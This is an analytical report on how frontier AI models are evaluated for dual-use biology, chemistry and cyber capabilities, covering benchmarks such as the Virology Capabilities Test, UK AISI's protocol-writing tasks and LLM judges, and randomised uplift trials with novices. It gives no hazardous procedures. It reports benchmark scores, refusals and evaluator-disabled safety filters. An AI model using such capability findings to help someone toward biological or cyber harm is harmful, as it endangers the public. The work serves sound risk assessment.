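A check on 50 answers also gives only a rough estimate of the judge's bias. If the judge and the expert disagreed about whether five of the 50 were correct, the margin of error would be about nine points in either direction. That is precise enough to detect a bias that would erase models' whole lead in biology, but not to rule out one that would erase a narrow lead, which may be what they have in chemistry. UK AISI could get a more precise estimate by pooling its checks across many models, and publishing the result would be useful.

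### A virology test with specialists

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. The virologists they tested answered questions in their own speciality, which removes one of the doubts about UK AISI's baselines.

The full test has 322 questions on practical virology, many with images, according to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs it. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm, but leave out general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous.

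The experts averaged only 21.1% on the text-only questions, even though the questions were in their own field, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test and beat every expert who had taken it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model in SecureBio's tests to beat every expert.

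The format partly explains why the experts' score is so low. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used static biology tests in this format, with four to ten statements per question. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues.

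On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 77% of the time will get the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.77⁶). Someone who is right 90% of the time will get about 53%. This assumes that mistakes are independent, which they won't quite be, but it shows how a 13-point difference in judgement can produce a score two and a half times as high. The strict marking is defensible, since one bad piece of advice can ruin an experiment, but the scores don't show that GPT-5.5 knows two and a half times as much as a virologist. Its 52% also includes the image questions, which the experts' 21% excludes.

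Comparing models with experts is also no longer much use for measuring progress on this test. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists and GPT-5.5 beat all of them, so later models can't rank any higher. But GPT-5.5 still got nearly half the questions wrong, so models could improve a lot without a ranking against these experts showing it.

SecureBio gave the same model three newer tests:

- On molecular biology methods that any laboratory would need, it scored 56.2%.
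- On work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse, it scored 64.7%.
- On World Class Bio, 96 free-text questions about knowledge that only a handful of leading specialists have, it scored 53.2%.

It again outscored the experts on all three tests, except for one person who had answered only two of the World Class Bio questions. SecureBio often gives experts only part of a test, so a comparison with a single expert can be based on only a few questions.

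Refusals make it harder to compare models. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the questions on the test. GPT-5.5 refused almost none, and OpenAI had turned off its biological content filter for the assessment. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores. This is sensible for measuring knowledge, but a model that refuses the hardest questions will get too high a score.

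### Public tests are wearing out

Tests by other groups show a trend similar to UK AISI's. GPQA is a public multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology, written by PhD-level experts to be hard to answer with a web search. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to *FrontierScience* (2026), which introduces OpenAI's harder set of science questions.

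GPQA is a useful cross-check on UK AISI's own tests because different people wrote the questions and the answers can be marked without an LLM. However, the questions have been online for years, so some of the answers may be in models' training data. This is much less likely with UK AISI's private questions. Models also score 92% on GPQA, which leaves little room to show improvement.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, examines what biology tests can still show about new models. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A task that every recent model passes, or that every one fails, can't help tell them apart.

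Many tasks had stopped being informative, but a set of difficult ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, at least in theory, relevant to real-world risk, which makes them more worrying than an equal rise on textbook questions. UK AISI publishes only averages for its question sets, so outsiders can't tell which kind of question accounted for the rise in models' biology scores.

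### The evidence on chemistry is thinner

| Test | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI biology questions | 38% | about 61% (2025) |
| UK AISI biology troubleshooting | 44% | just under 84% (2025) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 21.1% (text-only questions) | 52.0% (all questions, GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| UK AISI chemistry questions | 48% | no score in the text |
| UK AISI chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | no score in the text |
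| WMDP-Chemistry | 43.3% | all frontier models tested above the experts (2025) |
| DualChem | not reported | about 67% for the best models (October 2026) |

Only one of the four groups of questions in UK AISI's 2024 tests was about chemistry. Chemistry also seems to have no equivalent of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which specialists answered questions in their own field.

WMDP-Chemistry is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 43.3% and found that every frontier model it covered scored well above it. But each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25%, and the experts scored only 18 points better than that. Such a low baseline suggests that many of the questions were poor or outside the experts' own fields.

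ChemBench is a broader test of chemical knowledge and reasoning. Its developers surveyed chemists through a web application to get a human baseline, according to *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that models beat the chemists in every topic but couldn't reliably reason about chemistry or judge how well they had done. The second weakness is serious when people use a model for advice, because they can't rely on it to indicate when an answer is a guess.

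DualChem, the benchmark that Scale AI built with the American centre, is the newest of these tests. According to a Scale executive, the government chose chemistry as the subject. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis. FedScoop reports that models generally got about 50% right and the best about 67%, but gives no score for human chemists. A proper expert baseline would make the test far more useful to the government.

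### What a right answer leaves out

These tests provide good evidence that models know a great deal of biology and can give useful written advice, often better than a single expert would give on the same question. UK AISI described its 2024 questions as focused on "knowledge retrieval" and planned to add longer tasks.

None of the tests involves physical work. A model doesn't have to handle a pipette, obtain materials or keep cells alive over a weekend. It also doesn't have to decide, after three weeks of poor results, whether to change the method or start again.

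A written question also makes the model's task easier, because someone has already noticed that something is wrong, worked out which details matter and written them down. A real novice may not notice the problem for days, or may leave out their own mistake because they don't know it matters. UK AISI's novice-style questions imitate some of this, but the people who wrote them knew the answers.

Besides lacking hands-on skill, novices who use AI models can get wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, discusses a SecureBio and RAND analysis of conversations between novices and AI models during a laboratory trial in 2025. The models frequently gave incorrect advice. In the same year, UK AISI found that every frontier model it tested outperformed experts at troubleshooting. Both findings can be true because the experts' own scores were low enough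 for a model to beat them and still often be wrong. Even the best models, at 84%, fell short on about one troubleshooting question in six, and a novice would be less likely than an expert to notice the errors.

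## Tests of written laboratory protocols and biological design

UK AISI uses long-form tasks to test whether models can plan an experiment from scratch and write a full laboratory protocol for it. This is harder than explaining why an experiment failed, which can be done in a short answer, because it requires choosing among several published methods, putting a long series of decisions in a workable order and writing it all down for the person at the bench. UK AISI also tests a related skill, designing biological molecules on a computer, by giving models databases and software.

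UK AISI reports that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024 and now outperform PhD-level experts at writing them. It has published much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### How a long-form task works

Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink described the method in *Long-Form Tasks* in December 2024. They wanted a faster substitute for an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have an AI model with people who do not. Such studies can take weeks, and companies release models too often for the institute to run one on each.

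The request is short and states only a goal. In the published example, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new trait spread to other plants. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), about ten times as long as a good answer to a typical short question. The institute expects a human expert would need several hours to write a perfect answer.

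UK AISI runs each task in several ways to see what a model can do with help. The model may answer once, revise its answer after generic follow-up questions, or revise it after a critique from a second copy of itself. It may also work from memory, search the web or receive relevant papers that experts chose.

An LLM judge then grades the protocol from 0 to 10, using a rubric that experts wrote for that task. The judge works up through the rubric's levels and stops at the first requirement that the protocol fails, so a single omission can cap the score. UK AISI calls a protocol "feasible" if it scores 5 or more. A lower score means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work as written.

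This strict rule can hide large differences. Two protocols that lack the same component might both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The judge therefore also gives partial credit. It treats the requirements as a single list, awards one to four points for each requirement met, and reports the total as a percentage of the points available.

In the 2024 method, the judge model graded each protocol ten times and UK AISI reported the median grade. For the results it published in 2025, UK AISI used two judge models. Using models from different developers can reduce the risk that a judge gives higher grades to writing like its own.

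### What the human graders found

On the petunia task, the judge rated 86% of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible. The next best model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 61%. Claude's score rose by 30% when it received the experts' choice of papers, while o1-preview did about as well without them. Finding the right literature apparently no longer limited o1-preview's performance.

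UK AISI also had two human experts grade five randomly chosen protocols per task from those the judge had passed. On the petunia task, the experts downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the judge often accepted a generic description of one component that the rubric required the protocol to name.

This may not matter much in the lab. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component makes the experiment more likely to work, and whether even an expert would name it when asked so broadly. They also do not say how many of the downgraded protocols fell below 5. If the sample was typical of o1-preview, its share of feasible protocols would drop from 86% to about 26% if all of them did, and stay at 86% if none did.

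The human graders also saw only protocols that the judge had passed, so when they checked feasibility they could find undeserved passes but not undeserved failures. Undeserved failures do happen, because a protocol that uses a sound method missing from the rubric gets a low score. The judge had no means of checking facts and sometimes credited a protocol with information that it did not contain, which could lead to undeserved passes.

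Pencharz and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated strongly with experts' grades only after several rounds of work on the rubric and the judge's instructions. Most of that work has to be repeated for each new task, which probably explains why UK AISI had only a handful of tasks at the end of 2024 but hundreds of short questions.

### Feasible protocols since late 2024

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for three long-form tasks, one each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. All three involve procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The best models first reached the threshold of 5 in late 2024. A year later, UK AISI wrote that models could "consistently" produce detailed and accurate protocols for a range of complex tasks.

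The date depends partly on how UK AISI combines scores. It normally averages a model's ten attempts. A model that writes five protocols scoring 8 and five scoring 1 averages 4.5, which is below the threshold of 5 and looks infeasible on a chart, even though half its protocols would pass. A model that writes five scoring 10 and five scoring 2 averages 6, even though half its protocols would fail. The percentage of protocols that score at least 5, which UK AISI published for the petunia task, is easier to interpret, and it would be good to have it for these three tasks too.

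The designers intended higher scores to mean a better chance of success, with 10 meaning near certainty, but a score of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% chance. Every protocol scoring below 5 would fail, so a score of 4 means a chance close to zero, not 40%. Above 5, the link between requirements met and chance of success comes from the judgement of a small group of experts. Pencharz and colleagues would have preferred the consensus of a larger group.

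They also suggest getting closer to a real probability by grading each part of a procedure separately and multiplying the chances. If a procedure has eight parts that are each 95% likely to work, and the parts succeed or fail independently, the whole procedure has a 66% chance of working (0.95⁸).

### Trying the protocols in a laboratory

As well as grading the text of protocols, UK AISI checked selected ones in a real laboratory and reports that they proved feasible. This is the strongest evidence in this part of its work, because an LLM judge's grades could match a rubric perfectly and still be wrong about what happens in an experiment.

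However, UK AISI does not say how many protocols it tried, which of the three tasks they came from, what scores they had or whether any failed. The success rate we can infer depends heavily on the number tried. If UK AISI tried three protocols and all worked, the true success rate for such protocols could still be as low as 37%, since at that rate all three would work about 5% of the time. If it tried ten and all worked, the same reasoning gives a success rate of at least 74%.

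To show that 5 is the right threshold, the institute would also need to try some protocols that scored 3 or 4. If some of those worked, the rubric would be too strict, and models might have been writing usable protocols before late 2024.

UK AISI does not disclose who did the laboratory work, which also matters. A trained scientist will often fill a gap in a protocol without noticing, whereas a beginner might fail with the same protocol. Even a good protocol can fail for reasons that nobody wrote down, and Pencharz and colleagues thought it unclear whether success on long-form tasks would carry over to laboratory work, where people learn by trial and error.

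### Do models write better protocols than experts?

UK AISI lists protocol generation among the skills at which models now outperform PhD-level experts. The method for testing this skill had no expert baseline in December 2024, which Pencharz and colleagues named as a limitation. A year later, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* included an expert baseline for all three tasks.

The report doesn't give the experts' actual scores on these tasks, so a reader can't tell how impressive it is to beat the experts. If they averaged 4 out of 10, a model could beat them with a protocol that would not work, whereas beating an average of 8 would take a very good protocol. The report's chart of relative scores runs from −4 to 6, which would fit an expert average of about 4, but the charting software may simply have set those limits.

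The comparison would be difficult even with the numbers. According to UK AISI, an expert takes several hours to write a protocol that a model produces in seconds. Experts may well become less careful over that time. UK AISI does not say how long its experts had or what it paid them.

Experts also usually write for other experts and leave out what any trained colleague would know. A model can write for a beginner on request and is under little pressure to be brief. The judge looks for stated details, so it may treat an expert's reasonable omission as a gap in knowledge. UK AISI was aware of this problem. In discussing the petunia task, Pencharz and colleagues advise rubric writers to consider how much detail they could reasonably expect from a human expert. But UK AISI has not published what it told the experts about their readers, or whether the experts knew what sort of detail would earn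 marks.

A beginner is better off with a protocol that spells everything out, so a model's win over an expert on completeness matters if the worry is that models help beginners. It is much weaker evidence that the model understands the procedure better than the expert does.

Models may have had another advantage, because under the 2024 method they could revise their protocols after follow-up questions or a critique, and UK AISI does not say whether the experts could do the same. It also does not report how often the judge agreed with human graders on protocols written by people.

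The public evidence supports the claim that models can write protocols that work, at least sometimes and for some procedures. Models may also write better protocols than experts do, but outsiders have very little evidence to check that claim.

In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio tested planning without a rubric. Its scientists gave the model a set of samples and a research aim from a real project and asked it to propose experiments. The proposals largely matched what the project's researchers had gone on to do, according to SecureBio. Their study had not yet been published, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answer in its training data. This was only one case, and SecureBio's own staff judged the match, but the method is a promising way to test planning without rewarding length.

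### Design with databases and software

UK AISI tests whether models can design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. This design work happens entirely on a computer. The model works as an agent, meaning that software lets it search the web and run specialist programs over many steps. It has to identify the right pieces of DNA, retrieve them from online databases, join them in the correct order and produce a correctly formatted file.

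The retrieval part has two versions. In the easy one, the institute gives the model the database reference for each piece, so the model only has to query the database correctly. In the hard one, it describes the goal and leaves the model to work out which pieces it needs and where to find them. By 2025 the best models had scored 100% on the easy version and improved on the hard one, though UK AISI gives no score for the hard version in its text.

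Models still struggled with the whole task. They could collect the pieces but made mistakes such as putting them together in the wrong order. UK AISI suggests that AI assistance might cut this kind of design work from weeks to days. That seems plausible for a specialist who can spot and fix a wrong order, but much less so for a beginner, and UK AISI reports no timed comparison. It also gives no expert baseline for this test, so its results show progress over time but not how models compare with biologists.

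### Agents at design work in 2026

Newer tests suggest that the late 2025 finding is already out of date. ABC-Bench, the test on which every model beat the median expert, has two DNA design tasks and one that involves programming a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues argue that such tasks are most informative when they match successive stages of a longer process, because evaluators can then estimate whether a model could complete the whole process. An agent that does well at each stage separately may still fail to connect them, as the models UK AISI tested did.

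SecureBio ran ABC-Bench on the pre-release GPT-5.5. The model matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three tasks and outscored the median expert, but it did not set a record on any of them. SecureBio's reviewers thought it reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as indenting a script wrongly. Liu and colleagues had corrected this sort of mistake in the human experts' code. If nobody corrected the model's code, the comparison slightly disadvantaged the model.

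Refusals made the results harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at one of the DNA tasks, even with its content filter off. But after refusing, it typically submitted an answer anyway, which was often partly correct.

Refusals were a bigger problem on the *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, which covers protein design in nine tasks, from planning to checking the finished design. SecureBio has human baselines for three of them. GPT-5.5 refused in more than half of its runs on most of the tasks, and in every run on one. After stating a refusal, it would offer a supposedly safer alternative, carry on working and sometimes finish much of the original task.

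Counting these refusals as zero would understate what the model can do. Excluding them, as SecureBio does in its question tests, can leave only a few runs to score, and it discards runs in which the model refused but did the work anyway. SecureBio found GPT-5.5 about level with other frontier models on ABLE when it excluded refusals, but warned that the large number of refusals limited what it could conclude.

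In a report on how agents use specialised biological tools, RAND noted that few benchmarks test whether an agent can choose and use the right tool for a design task. Most of these tools are AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text, and people normally need a lot of expertise to use them well. In RAND's own benchmark, the agent starts by choosing a tool.

Some developers keep parts of their biological AI tools private to protect their business or prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) introduced ReproBAIT, a test the institute built with SecureBio to find out whether this secrecy still works. A coding agent gets limited information about a published tool and has to write and train its own version. If agents can do this reliably, withholding parts of a tool offers much less protection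 than its developer might hope.

An agent could also pass by remembering the original tool's code from its training data, which would be weak evidence that it could rebuild a tool that was never released. *ReproBAIT* (2026), the paper on the test, describes using AI agents to search the transcripts for signs of this. The researchers also had LLM judges rate the complexity of various tools, and people checked the ratings.

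The American centre, CAISI, works in the same area but publishes much less. According to NIST's careers page for the centre, its Chem/Bio team evaluates "computational chemical and biological capabilities, including biomolecular prediction and design" and builds benchmarks to track the performance and usefulness of specialised chemical and biological models. The page gives no scores or expert baselines, and CAISI does not appear to have published any results of its own on design tasks in 2026.

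## Trials that compare people with and without AI

Uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with similar people who don't, and the difference in how well they do is the uplift. Uplift is closer than any test score to what governments worry about, which is that someone will succeed with a model who would have failed without one.

Whether a model beats experts on a test doesn't determine whether it provides uplift. A model may outscore virologists on questions about virology and still add little for a user who can't carry out its advice, or who could have found the same advice with a search engine. A model that scores below every expert can still help a beginner who has no expert to ask.

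The public results are mixed. Novices using models did much better at written and computer-based work in biology, but any gain in laboratory work was modest and uncertain. In cyber security, a trial found little clear uplift from 2025 chatbots, but by April 2026 AI agents could solve the same challenges almost unaided.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers choose at random who gets the model, because people who decide for themselves to use AI may differ from those who don't. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The organiser, Hack The Box, found sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. But the article doesn't describe any random assignment, so the experienced teams that set up agents may have been better prepared than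 those that didn't. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including ones nobody has thought to measure.

The control group usually has internet access. Without it, the measured benefit of AI would include information that people could already find on Wikipedia. Search engines now write AI summaries, so keeping AI out of the control group takes some effort. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post in them, so nobody could ask a human expert.

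Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results. A trial that measures 20 unrelated things will on average find one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level even if the model has no effect. Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome before participants started, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial had ended, but before anyone matched results to groups, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

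### UK AISI's odds ratio of 4.7

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Feasibility was judged from the written protocol using the institute's rubric for long-form tasks, and nobody in this comparison had to make the protocol work.

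Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If p is the share of people who succeed,

odds = p ÷ (1 − p).

If 20% of the control group wrote a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for the group with models, which is a probability of 1.175 ÷ 2.175, or 54%. If the control rate were 5%, the same calculation would give about 20%.

| Control group's success rate | Success rate with a model | Range implied by the interval | How many times as likely |
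|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3% to 7% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models make a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That would be roughly right only if almost nobody in the control group succeeded. UK AISI doesn't give the control group's success rate alongside its result, so readers can't tell whether models turned a rare success into an occasional one or a common success into a near certainty. The two cases would have quite different implications for security.

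The result also comes without the number of people, but the interval gives a rough idea of how much data lies behind it. The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d),

where the four letters are the numbers of successes and failures in each group. If the interval is the usual 95% one, the standard error is about 0.26. That would take about 150 protocols per group at a control rate of 20%, or almost 400 per group at 5%. So the finding probably doesn't rest on a handful of people, although each person may have written several protocols. Even the bottom of the interval is a substantial effect, and it seems safe to conclude that models help non-experts write better protocols.

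### UK AISI's novices in the laboratory

UK AISI has also studied novices doing laboratory work, and has published two sentences of results. It reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed.

Neither finding measures uplift. Some novices succeed at hard tasks without a model, so the success of novices who had one means little without a control group for comparison. Participants also chose how much to use the model, and the heavy users may have been more determined or better at laboratory work to begin with. Success may also have increased usage, since someone whose cells are still alive in the third week has more to ask about than someone whose cells died in the first.

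Hong and colleagues checked for the same pattern in their trial. People who used the models more had higher odds of growing cells successfully (1.39 times as high for a given increase in use), but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so there may be no relationship.

In December 2025, UK AISI said it aimed to release more of this research. Nearly a year later, no post title on its index suggests a full account of either the protocol study or the laboratory work.

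### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from a trial by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Active Site, an American research non-profit. Earlier trials of laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. This one had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

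Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician assigned 77 participants to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before they learned which group they were in.

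Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The virus can't replicate on its own, and laboratories consider its type relatively safe.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), and so did five people without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

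| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is in growing cells, with a P value of 0.059. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and the P value was 0.025. That's suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks this way. If models had no effect on any of them, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one P value this low.

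The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The evidence as a whole makes it fairly likely that models helped with this task.

### What a trial with nine successes can detect

The main result, 5.2% with models against 6.6% without, doesn't prove that models don't help. It counts people who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA, which four people with models and five without managed to do. Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result like this. By the table's percentages, about 14 people with models produced the virus, compared with about nine without, while about 12 with models and 14 without assembled the DNA.

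The control group had five successes, so the group with models would have needed about 13, or 17% of the group, for the difference to be statistically significant by the test the researchers used. That is more than two and a half times the control rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

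The researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The actual success rates in both groups were much lower than the researchers had expected, and also lower than the survey predictions.

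The researchers later calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Doubled odds would have meant a success rate of about 12%, compared with 6.6% in the control group. The chance of detecting a tripling of the odds was 73%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take roughly 300 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had.

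The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, as they did for written protocols in UK AISI's study, about 19 of the 77 people with models would have succeeded, and the trial would very probably have detected that. The two studies used different tasks and perhaps different models, but their results strongly suggest that models help people less with carrying out a protocol than with writing one.

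### The estimate of 1.4

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model accounts for differences in people's ability and task difficulty, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. With it, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any positive effect is about 85%.

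The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that there were too few successes for the planned one, so it deserves less weight. It also relies on the assumption that the tasks have something in common. The estimate for the core tasks is 1.32, even though fewer people completed them with AI than without, because the statistical model also uses the better results from other tasks. The assumption seems plausible, but a sceptic could reasonably reject it.

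The results for partial progress were similar. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people appear at every step and must complete each step of a task before the next, so an early lead tends to carry through. Still, it suggests that models helped people get started, which is useful to a beginner who would otherwise give up.

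The trial as a whole is probably best read as showing a modest gain. Hong and colleagues warn against using this result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Unlike in a real project, participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials from outside, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

### Biology on a computer

Uplift is much larger when the work involves no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices questions and design tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models got about 17% right after adjustment, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet.

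Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is another odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology methods, novices with models scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

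Only one set of tasks showed no gain. For those tasks, all participants received the scientific paper on which the tasks were based, and novices without models scored slightly higher than novices with them (58% against 53%). A model may add much less when a beginner already has the right paper, which supports the idea that some of its value lies in finding and selecting information.

The study is weaker evidence than its large effect suggests. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had programming experience, did the design tasks, typically one each. Some participants in both groups had experience evaluating language models, so they may have got more out of them than ordinary novices would. But the effect is so large on most of the tests that these problems are unlikely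 to account for all of it.

Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, almost twice the assisted novices' score. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, which is normally good practice, but a novice who overrules a more accurate model will often make the answer worse.

### Trials of hacking

UK AISI commissioned the main public uplift study in cyber security from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 157 people with different levels of skill, half of whom were given AI tools. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, each of which took a chain of steps to break into a practice system.

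Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so those attacks provided very little evidence about uplift. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The differences were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them enough basic skill and motivation to continue. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory.

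Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences are also not statistically significant, and they exclude everyone who failed, so they don't compare the full randomly assigned groups. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have dropped out, the comparison would understate the time AI saved.

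Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured roughly what a member of the public could get from the models in 2025, whereas Hong and colleagues used models with the biological filters removed.

Other studies of people using AI for hacking are harder to interpret as evidence of uplift. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour competition, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. This is a good way to learn how people work with AI and whether people hold the AI back, but there was no comparable group without the assistant to show how much it helped.

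### Why high scores and small gains can both be true

By mid-2025, models outscored experts on troubleshooting questions and on many other biology tests. That summer, 77 novices with access to leading models did little better in a laboratory than 76 novices without access. Both findings are probably correct.

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by watching and practising. This fits with the fact that participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The results for individual tasks fit less well. Models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on clean technique and a trained eye. They didn't help at all with assembling DNA, which involves more planning and sequence analysis and so ought to suit a model.

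The participants' conversations with the models partly explain this. People could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To assemble DNA, they needed the model to analyse sequences and pick particular materials, and it often got these wrong. Novices would also have struggled to notice the errors. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

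Novices in a laboratory also have to spot and describe problems themselves, whereas a written test sets the problem out for them. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image in eight weeks. In the computer-based study, novices using models did worse than the models alone, which suggests that much useful information fails to reach novices in conversation, even when no laboratory is involved.

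Good advice also has a limited effect when a project has many steps that must all work. Suppose there are ten. Five depend on knowing what to do, and a novice with the internet gets each right 80% of the time. The other five depend on manual skill, and the novice gets each right 70% of the time. The chance of finishing is 0.8⁵ × 0.7⁵, or about 5.5%. If a model raises the success rate on each knowledge step to 95% but doesn't improve manual skill, the chance of finishing rises to about 13%. Novices would make three-quarters fewer mistakes about what to do, but 87% of them would still fail, and a trial as small as Active Site's would miss the improvement about half the time.

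In this example, the number of people who succeed more than doubles, which should worry a security official a little more than the word "modest" suggests. But the example also shows why a model's score on the knowledge steps is a poor guide to what its users will accomplish.

### Are these trials out of date when they appear?

Companies release new models every few months, and a trial takes longer than that to plan, run and analyse. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The strongest evidence that trial results go out of date comes from RAND's follow-up to its cyber trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run programs and work in steps. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an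 hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had eight hours and used 2025 chatbots, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

The follow-up describes AI capabilities as of April 2026, so the original trial's reassuring result was already out of date when RAND published it on 28 May.

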